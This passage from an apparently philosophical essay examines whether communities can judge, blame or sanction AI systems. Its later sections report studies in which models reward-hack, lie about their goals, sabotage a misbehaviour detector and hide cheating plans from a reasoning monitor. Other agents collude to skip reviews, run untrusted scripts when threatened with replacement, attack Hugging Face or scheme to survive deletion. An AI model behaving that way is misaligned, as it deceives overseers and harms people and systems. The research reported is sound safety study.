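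Hume knew that people favour those close to them. A master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, but he doesn't conclude that the servant has the finer character. People correct for this bias by taking a general point of view that others can share.

Hume also thought that people who praise an act are really praising the motive behind it. He denied that a useful object could be virtuous, because people's feelings towards it do not include esteem. Anyone who applies his account to machines must therefore either find motives in the machine or accept approval based on its conduct alone.

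In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith relied on an "impartial spectator" who imagines being in someone's place and asks whether he can share that person's feelings. People learn to judge themselves by seeing how others react to them, but Smith thought they could then appeal from the public's verdict to the impartial spectator's. He mentions Jean Calas, an innocent man whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for murdering his son. Smith would probably have agreed with Sparrow about punishing machines, since he held that a proper target of resentment must be able to feel pain.

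The American philosopher Roderick Firth went further in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would feel a certain kind of approval for it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone, and is consistent and otherwise normal. If the woman's fall had caused internal bleeding that nobody noticed, the townspeople might approve of the robot's silence, but Firth's observer would not.

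An ideal observer would make fewer mistakes than a community, but nobody can consult one. If right conduct is whatever such an observer would approve of, a poll of the community is at best evidence of what the observer would approve of.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted his test to morality. In the conversational form of their moral Turing test, the judge asks only about moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from the person. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle which moral theory is correct before using it.

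A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so Allen and his co-authors also described a comparative form, in which the judge says whether the machine or the person is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, point out that someone who says it is good to help others may never help anyone. Allen and his co-authors had tried to meet this worry by giving the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine did, but Thomas and Hussain reply that describing an action is different from performing it. That seems too strict, since courts also work from descriptions. The judge would be assessing the machine's conduct if engineers took the descriptions from accurate records of what it did, but might be assessing only its writing if the machine wrote them.

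Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, develop the comparative form of that test. They note that people call a woman generous because of how she behaves, so robots may need no further test. Their design for a robot that could pass starts from the work of the logician Arthur Prior. The robot would represent the present situation, the different futures that could follow, and the moral rules that apply. It would then work out what it ought to do, using principles such as the rule that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

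Prior thought this calculation would require a complete description of the situation and of the rules, which nobody has. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that such a robot could work only in a limited domain and would need repeated revision. Their example is from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective or a 12-year-old girl from drowning. It saves the detective because he is more likely to survive, but he remains sure that a human would have tried to save the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use this example to argue that people will always be able to find a case where they are right to reject a formal system's recommendation.

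But some people would side with the robot, and a comparative test would only record how many took each side. To show that the detective is right, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm need an argument about what people owe one another, and they take one from the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that a moral Turing test is not enough to evaluate a machine's behaviour. They prefer verification, in which engineers design a system transparently, so that it explicitly represents how it bases its decisions on norms. A judge who sees only the care robot's answers may like them for bad reasons. If an inspector can read the robot's rule about keeping secrets, they can also ask what the robot would do if the patient were confused or bleeding.

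Verification is better for finding out which norms a robot follows, but somebody still has to decide whether those norms are good, so a community's judgement might have a role in choosing them. Verification is also difficult to apply to language models, because developers don't write a model's norms into it as rules that an inspector could read.

### How people rated the answers of language models

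Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both forms of the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but left out the conversation. A representative sample of 299 US adults completed the survey, and the researchers analysed 286 of the responses. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

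In each pair, a university student wrote one passage and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68, but took GPT-4's first answer each time. The participants, who didn't yet know that a machine was involved, rated GPT-4 higher on seven of ten questions, including which author was more virtuous, fair and trustworthy. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Their preference was fairly modest, as the average participant agreed with GPT-4 about two more times than with the students over the ten pairs.

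The researchers then told the participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. About 80% of them identified the chatbot's passage more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the one that requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person.

GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer than the students', and many participants mentioned differences in length and word choice. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

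Style is less likely to explain a later result. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example so that it would write like him. The 187 raters, who included business students, academics and clergy, rated the two sources about equally useful, and preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they had to choose. *Scientific American* reported a stronger result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whose advice 900 evaluators rated as more moral and trustworthy than Appiah's.

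Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 other people about the same dilemmas. Of those who had seen no advice, 73% said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI. Among people who saw both pieces of advice with the sources named, 53% found the human's more useful. When the researchers hid the sources, 46% did.

The majority therefore changed sides when it knew who had written what. If a majority's preference decided which advice was better, labelling GPT-4's advice would turn it from the better advice into the worse. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar effect with older GPT-3.5 models. On dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with people's. But across all kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whatever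 the true source.

Developers have replaced all these models, and people might rate newer ones differently. The label's effect probably depends less on the model, because it comes from the people judging. Supporters of the criterion version have to say which approval counts. Firth's observer would know who wrote the advice but have no prejudice about it, and it is unclear how a survey could meet both conditions.

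A model and a community may reach similar verdicts on different grounds. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' rankings of the doctor's moral character matched people's, but the models described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Hume thought that people who praise an act are praising its motive, so he might have said that the models and the people were approving of different things.

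### Norms as patterns of approval

The passages about the T-shirt and the robbery were about different kinds of norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues explain both kinds by how people approve and disapprove in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which predates their paper on personhood. They ask what makes conduct appropriate, which varies with the setting. For example, swearing is appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant but not for a kindergarten assistant.

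Their account begins with conventions, which are patterns that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. If someone edited your memories so that you remembered people always greeting each other with "duck duck duck", you would start saying it too. Approval and disapproval can also be conventional. On this theory, a behaviour is a norm when people throughout a society, including strangers, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative.

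Sanctions can maintain a norm only if people respond to them. Leibo and colleagues define this sensitivity by comparing someone's memories with and without an episode in which an act met with disapproval. In simplified form:

P(act | memories with the disapproval) < P(act | memories without it)

Disapproval can change the behaviour of agents it was not aimed at. A care robot might become less likely to gossip about patients after learning that people had told off a nurse for doing so. Unlike a reward signal, disapproval of one person's conduct can change what everyone who hears about it regards as appropriate. A large enough group can change a norm in this way, though no individual can do it alone.

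Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that developers should look for a goal that all of humanity secretly shares. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Leibo and colleagues object that this proposal treats moral disagreement as misunderstanding or lack of time to think. They believe some disagreements would remain, and that societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and norms for managing conflict. Any decision about an AI system that many groups share will please some more than others, so they think it is important to keep those who lose out engaged in society.

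Their theory does not treat a community's approval as the test of whether an action is right. They say that what is appropriate may not be morally good, and mention that people once considered slavery appropriate. A machine that followed every norm of its community would act appropriately, but might help to do something terrible.

### Society in the loop

Iyad Rahwan, one of Leibo's co-authors, had proposed a procedure for machines in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018). An automated system has a "human in the loop" when a person supervises it and can correct it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. One supervisor may be enough if everyone affected wants the same thing. But the software in self-driving cars affects passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, whose interests conflict.

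Rahwan defines society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. The affected groups negotiate which values the system should serve, then monitor whether it complies with the agreement. As with older social contract theories, critics can question whether anyone actually agreed to the contract.

Negotiation may be hard partly because one person's own views can conflict. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan found that people generally approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to ride in one. A carmaker may therefore get different answers depending on whether it asks people as citizens or as customers. Under Rahwan's contract, people would at least have to discuss this conflict, which a poll would not require.

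### Approved because it is right?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man tells Socrates that pious acts are the ones the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love them because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. The same question arises about a community's judgement of a machine. Suppose a care robot drags a patient out of bed by the arm, and everyone disapproves because it hurt him. If that is a good reason, the pain seems to have made the act wrong before anyone disapproved. If it is not, their disapproval would seem arbitrary, and they might as well have disapproved of the robot for speaking softly.

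A follower of Hume can answer by comparing morality with humour. People laugh at a joke because of its timing and surprise ending, but perhaps being funny just means tending to amuse people. Similarly, people may disapprove of the robot because it caused pain, while pain counts against an act only because people respond to it as they do. On this view, disapproval is not arbitrary, but if people came to enjoy watching robots hurt patients, hurting patients would apparently stop being wrong. Hume's follower can avoid this by defining "wrong" in terms of the responses people have now, but would then have to explain why today's responses should set the standard.

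A comparison with mathematics counts against this view. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would copy their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would not be good at mathematics, and a system that only predicts people's moral verdicts may likewise lack moral competence. Everyone agrees that a majority can be wrong about division, but supporters of the criterion version deny that a whole community could be mistaken about right and wrong in the same way, so they will not accept the comparison without further argument.

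The criterion version is most convincing for conventions. A self-driving car should keep left in Britain because people there do so and expect others to, and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral may be wrong only because mourners mind. A town could let approval decide such matters without letting it decide whether robots may steal from people.

That requires people to know which of their norms are conventions. Aharoni and colleagues say that ordinary people reliably make this distinction. Leibo (2025) is more doubtful, in a talk with the same title as the paper on appropriateness. His reason is that people can feel righteous anger at someone who wears hot pink to a funeral. If he is right, a town might mistake some of its conventions for moral truths and build them into every robot it buys.

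### The reformer whom everyone condemns

In 1835 a mob in Boston seized the newspaper editor William Lloyd Garrison, who was demanding the immediate abolition of slavery, and dragged him through the streets with a rope around him. If a community's approval makes conduct right, a reformer like Garrison is mistaken until enough people agree with him. He cannot say "everyone here approves of this, but it is wrong" without contradicting himself. A robot on a Georgia plantation that refused to help recapture people who had escaped would have acted wrongly by the owners' standards, though almost everyone would now approve.

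One could correctly reply that the enslaved people also belonged to the community and that nobody had asked them. But the claim that their views should count is itself a moral claim, which the owners would have rejected. A wider vote also wouldn't help a reformer who speaks for animals, because animals can't vote.

Supporters of the criterion version can instead appeal to idealised judges. Firth's observer would know what slavery was like for enslaved people and would gain nothing from it, so Garrison could have been right all along. But the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers might respond differently to the same act. Socrates' question also applies here, because if the observer disapproves of slavery on account of the suffering, the suffering may be what makes it wrong. There is also a practical problem, since developers cannot collect ratings from an ideal observer.

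Others ask only for agreement on procedure. Someone can accept that an election was fair and still think the voters chose badly. A reformer could accept that care robots must follow the town's rule about secrets while campaigning to change it. This demand is more attractive when made of machines than of people. If a robot defies the town, the residents may be unable to tell whether it has seen something they missed or is malfunctioning, and thousands of copies might do the same. But people need moral arguments to decide which procedures are fair, and no vote could make it acceptable for a robot to help enslave someone.

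The least ambitious reply is to treat approval only as evidence that a machine acted well. The reformer then poses no paradox, because the slaveholders profited from what they were judging, which made their approval poor evidence. People may also approve of a machine because it flatters them or because they don't know what it did. Anyone who relies on approval therefore needs a way to tell when it is reliable, and asking the same people whether they approve of their own judgement would not be enough.

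## What reward, threats and disapproval do to present AI systems

A town's disapproval of a care robot can change what the robot does only through training, words in its input, or some consequence outside the robot. Some people who deny that machines can be punished suspect that nothing inside a machine would receive the punishment. Experiments on training and on words in the input can partly settle whether they are right.

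### Does a model get its reward?

In standard reinforcement learning, the training process scores a model and adjusts its parameters after the model has acted. Ringer (2022) therefore argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* against the common comparison with dog training, in which a dog learns to sit because it likes the biscuits it gets for sitting. If the model were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious, and wake up again slightly altered, without ever seeing a score. Ringer instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog ever getting a biscuit.

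Breeding is also an imperfect analogy, because training gradually changes one model rather than selecting from a hundred. A closer analogy is a vet who adjusts one dog's brain every night. Ringer's main point still holds, because that dog would get no biscuit either.

Ringer was restating part of an argument from Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then try to press the button itself, since the presses have strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. If it wants rubbish off the floor, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so might train it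 to care about the button instead.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He thinks training could produce one, but he rejects two common reasons for expecting it. The first is that some learning procedures provably end up maximising reward. The proofs assume, in effect, that the agent explores everything, and Turner points out that a person who learned that way would inevitably travel across the world to take cocaine. The second is that training selects for high reward, which is true, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. Ringer gives the example of an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. This casts doubt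 on Sripada's argument, which assumes that the reward function determines what an agent seeks.

Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This seems most plausible for an agent that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most.

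Training might also favour reward-seeking over narrower aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training more often strengthens a way of thinking that applies to every task. "Score well" always applies, whereas a concern with rubbish helps only where there is rubbish. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike the robot, they may already produce thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner said in his essay that he had not yet analysed their case.

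There is some evidence that models reason more about the reward process after further training for capabilities. Researchers quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* saw this happen. But a model that reasons about reward may still care about other things, just as a student who wonders what the examiner wants may still care about history. Since models with different motives can give the same answers, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reward-seeking more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

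Even if Turner and Ringer are right, models may be more like people than they seem. Turner's example of learning from reward is a person eating pizza. The taste triggers a signal in the brain that strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and the diner doesn't see that signal either. The diner gets the pizza and the pleasure of eating it. A model's parameters change much as the diner's brain does, so in that sense something in the model receives the reward, but the model seems to get nothing that corresponds to the pizza.

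### The same reward, with and without permission

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The Decoder reported in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* that the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to deceive people. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless, made-up answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Later training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

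The researchers then changed the instructions that the model read during training. Some versions allowed cheating and others strictly forbade it, but cheating earned the same reward either way. Models trained with permission to cheat showed far less deception and sabotage, while those trained with the strictest warnings showed the most.

The reward was the same whether the model had been permitted to cheat or warned against it, and only the text it had read before acting differed. If training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded act, as Turner argues, that difference could explain the result. A model that cheats after a warning has to disregard its instructions, so the reward strengthens its readiness to disregard them, which may later show up as sabotage, whereas a model that cheats with permission is following its instructions. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that a model that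 treats cheating as allowed does not go on to associate it with other kinds of misconduct.

Children can learn in a similar way. If a father forbids his son to take biscuits but lets him keep every one he steals, the boy learns to take biscuits and may also conclude that his father doesn't mean what he says. The experiment shows that the effect of a reward can depend on whether the act broke a rule, but not that the model drew any such conclusion about its developers. Rule-breaking couldn't affect the small system that chose between truth and deception, because it had no instructions to break.

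### Tips, threats and points

Users can also promise models rewards or threaten them with punishment. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better when threatened. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested this the same year in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* by adding offers of tips or threats to difficult exam questions. Neither changed the models' overall accuracy much, although the wording could help or hurt on individual questions in ways that were hard to predict.

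That is weak evidence about whether threats can influence a model's choices. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question still won't know it if they are offered money. A better test would give a model the chance to succeed by breaking a rule.

The research company AE Studio set up such a situation, as TechRadar reported in *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*. Nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a password-like token secret. Other agents had posted the solution on a forum, but joining it required handing over the token and running an untrusted script. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents who were not threatened. The threat made the agents less obedient, presumably because it penalised failure and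 not rule-breaking.

Promised points may have a similar effect. An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, described an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and shared bonus points for every correct verdict. They were told to approve work only after reading its complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Obeying the rule therefore meant rejecting good work and losing the bonus. In 94% of the series of tasks, the agents colluded to approve work without the full log. One wrote that the instruction was only a guideline and that it would accept to maximise its gain.

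Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents to prove mathematical conjectures and warned each of them that cheating would earn zero credit. Fourteen percent cheated anyway (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). Every agent received the warning, so we can't tell how many it deterred. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, some agents audited fraudulent proofs, alerted their peers and staged boycotts.

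### Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents learn what a group tolerates by watching how it treats others, as people often do. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that just returned the test's expected answer.

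Many of the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Vaid varied what the record contained and how it labelled a cheat. These results, from several experiments, are all for the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
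| An accepted cheat | 96% |

Agents copied a cheat less often when an audit had condemned it than when it had been accepted. But agents that saw a condemned cheat still cheated far more often than agents that saw only honest work. This second result is the opposite of the sensitivity to disapproval that Leibo and colleagues describe.

The likely reason is that agents also learned how to cheat from the record. Agents whose correct code had failed could now see code that passed. By contrast, a nurse who hears a colleague being told off for gossiping learns nothing new about how to gossip, so the rebuke has a better chance of deterring her.

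A plain warning worked much better. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 18 of 84 when an honest teammate also posted a warning in the team chat. Timing also mattered. If the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The successful warnings pointed out that the test was faulty, and they may have worked by giving agents this information rather than by expressing disapproval. In another experiment, a neutral note disclosing the fault roughly halved copying by an older model, GPT-4.1.

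Vaid suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, and some cited it in their written reasoning. Internal measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, are consistent with this. On a scale where 1 means that someone had told the model cheating was permitted, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, though the margins of error overlap.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An agent's response to its peers' approval therefore seems to depend on how its developers trained it as well as on what kind of machine it is.

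### Four conditions for receiving a consequence

None of these labels or threats changed a model's parameters. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, think that accountability requires a sanction to durably change the system that produced the conduct, not just affect it temporarily. They call this consequence reception.

They compare today's agents to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who took part in a well-known gambling experiment. The patients could explain which choices were risky and predict the outcomes, but they kept making the harmful choices. Hu and Rong conclude that knowing about a consequence is not the same as letting it constrain what one does. They use "pain" for the corrective signal that would do this, whether or not anyone feels it, and argue that a system can receive such a signal only if it meets four conditions:

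- Boundary: there must be a definite entity for the sanction to affect. An AI agent combines a model, instructions, tools, memory and passwords, all of which people can swap, and users can often talk the model out of its safety training.
- Accumulation: consequences must build up in one continuing place. People can erase or edit an agent's working text, and several copies of "the same" agent can run at once.
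- Consolidation: an episode must become a lasting change. The parameters of a deployed model normally stay fixed.
- Response: what the system does next must depend on that change. Telling a model that it has been punished only adds words to its input, and the effect disappears with the words.

Hu and Rong conclude that current agents meet none of the four. Their argument about boundaries is the weakest, at least where it relies on how easily users can manipulate a model. Con artists also get people to act against their principles, and the victims are still definite people. Copying is a bigger problem, since a court that shut down one copy of the insurance agent might leave a thousand others selling policies.

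Retraining is harder for Hu and Rong to dismiss. If the developer trains the insurance agent not to lie and withdraws the old version, the change lasts and affects every customer. They reply that someone could keep running an old copy, or that later training could overwrite the change. Both possibilities are worth checking for, but they don't show that the change never took place. Hu and Rong's claim fits an agent between updates better than it fits a model and its developer over several years.

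Hu and Rong also overstate what deterrence requires. They say that it needs all four conditions, and object that fining a company run by AI agents would move money around without changing the agents. But most people whom prison deters have never been there. Arbel and colleagues' legal incentive argument requires only that an agent foresee a loss and take it into account. An agent could do this after reading about the fine, even if it did not remember any earlier one. The AE Studio experiment suggests that a threat can influence an agent in this way, though in that experiment it pushed the agents in the wrong direction. The four conditions apply much better to reform, which is impossible if the agent forgets.

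### Agents with lasting memory

Some agents keep notes. Suppose the insurance agent's software saves the entry "A customer complained that I misled her about flood cover, and the company suspended my account for a week" and loads it before every sale. A person with severe amnesia could learn from a rebuke in much the same way by writing it in a notebook. The notes would accumulate, last, and influence the next conversation, so the agent would seem to meet three of the conditions in a weak form. Hu and Rong object that people can detach an agent's memory or move it to another system. That is true, but someone could also steal the person's notebook, and both kinds of notes work until they are taken away.

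Notes may not work well in practice. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. These agents had picked up a bad habit rather than received a sanction, and their notes weren't meant to record disapproval. Still, the result supports Hu and Rong's suspicion that much of what an agent picks up in one conversation is lost before the next.

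Agents that keep updating their parameters during use would be a stronger test. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a model with a training cut-off stops learning before it is deployed, whereas people learn while they act. A sanction could have a lasting effect on an agent that also learned while acting, without its developer having to retrain it.

Punishment can also cause a lasting change that the punisher did not want. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalised it during training for planning to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, which made it harder to catch. Because its later behaviour changed, it had received the penalty in Hu and Rong's sense.

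Memory also doesn't solve the problem of boundaries. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents nearing the end of their runs took on risky experiments for the group. One reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. Threatening to shut down such an agent would achieve little, because it had almost nothing left to lose. Threatening the group's success might have had more effect. Arbel and colleagues give a similar example of twins who don't mind which of them gets what she wants.

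### Whom California sued

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack, and reserved 100 places for defendants it may name later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It did not name any of the agents. OpenAI had said the attack showed that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, the company had tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

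These two statements are compatible, because a company may be at fault for how it tested its agents even if nobody told them to attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled.

The state is asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $1.75 million, so the other orders could matter more. None of these measures would affect the agents directly. The lawsuit can change how future agents behave only if it leads OpenAI to train, test or restrict them differently.

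### Could any of this be good or bad for the system?

The "pain" that Hu and Rong describe need not involve any feeling. Researchers have begun to look inside language models to investigate whether present AI systems can feel anything, and so whether sanctions can hurt them.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. According to Hu and Rong's summary, the model has internal representations of emotion concepts that apply across many contexts and influence its preferences and how often it cheats on tasks, flatters users or resorts to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations functional emotions and say they do not imply subjective experience.

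*How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for such models. It adds that it is debatable whether the models' emotional computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, questions earlier studies of this kind because their texts named the emotion. A supposed "emotion circuit" might have detected the word "devastated" rather than the meaning of a devastating event. Keeman's paper appeared a few weeks before the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, so it can't have been a reply to them, but any such study has to rule out this possibility.

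Even if the representations do track emotional meaning, the model may not feel any emotion. A novelist can represent a character's despair, and work out what the character would do next, without feeling despair herself. The comparison is imperfect, because the representations affect the model's own behaviour and not only the story it is telling. Still, fear does more than affect a few kinds of behaviour, so even functionalists need not call such a state fear, and other philosophers would ask whether the model felt anything.

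These findings also don't show that a sanction produces the states in question. In the standard training that Ringer describes, a model finishes its answer before anything scores it, and the score never enters its input, so the model can't react to it. A fine doesn't enter the input either, unless someone mentions it. An angry message does, and might well activate a representation of distress. Of the three channels, words seem the most likely to upset a present model, if any can.

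Behaviour that looks like fear of death is also weak evidence of real fear. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day simulation by the startup Emergence, in which agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed that humans might end the simulation. But almost any task gives an agent a reason to avoid deletion, because a deleted agent can't finish it. Models also learn from human writing, in which people usually want to live. Similarly, the OpenAI agent that put its utility near zero was probably estimating its chances in the test rather than reporting misery.

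A system might be harmed even if it feels nothing. If getting what one wants is good in itself, as some philosophers think, then a fine that stopped an agent from reaching its goals could harm it. That depends on whether the agent really has desires. For a model that has stopped learning, the theories that Altehenger and colleagues applied to their ruthless taxi imply different answers.

Hu and Rong recognize that their proposal could make the question more pressing. They suggest that engineers might one day connect functional emotions to outside sanctions and to a system that keeps learning, so that the agent would retain something like distress about what it had done. They acknowledge that such an agent might suffer, and mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. They do not recommend building one. They say only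 that if people use agents without consequence reception for high-stakes work, humans will bear the consequences instead. For now, they want a person to have real control over each agent used this way.

It is also unclear why the lasting change would have to involve distress, since Cogley's "machine guilt" involves no pain. If machine guilt worked just as well, developers would have no reason to add distress, and Sparrow's dilemma is a reason to leave it out.

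## How people blame and punish machines, and what follows for the humans responsible

Nobody knows yet whether a sanction could hurt a machine, but many people want to punish machines. Researchers have measured this mainly by having participants read short invented stories, called vignettes, and rate how much blame or punishment each party deserves. Although these ratings can't settle whether a machine deserves blame, they can help show whether blaming machines does people some good, as Altehenger and Menges think, or leads them to overlook the humans responsible.

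### Wanting a punishment that won't work

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents, who each read a story in which an AI program, a robot or a person committed an offence in a medical or military setting. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the people. They held the machines moderately responsible (1.48) but thought them barely aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for people).

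Participants who were going to read about a machine first rated what punishing one could achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would deter the machine from offending again (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), but thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), and a court can't take assets from a machine that has none. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar answers.

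Lima and colleagues conclude that most participants wanted to punish machines while expecting little from it. Part of this apparent contradiction may come from averaging, because many participants wanted no punishment for the machine. Those who expected punishment to deter also tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Lima and colleagues suggest that people may mainly want to reform the machine. Their data count against this, since people who thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing didn't want to punish it more (a correlation of −0.02).

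The survey asked participants to rate whether punishment would deter the machine, but not whether it would make manufacturers more careful or show that a patient's death mattered. A participant could therefore rate every listed purpose low and still have a sensible reason to condemn the machine. The results fit Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish machines that don't deserve it, but they fit equally well with the view that blame is a form of protest.

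In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) asked participants about punishment and blame separately. Participants heard a small humanoid robot describe a decision it had made in a coal mine. A runaway train was about to kill four miners, and the robot decided not to switch it to a side track, where it would have killed one. For about half the participants, the robot also said it felt guilty and ashamed, and looked down while its eyes glowed blue. The researchers ran the study online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and then with 106 people in a Dutch laboratory.

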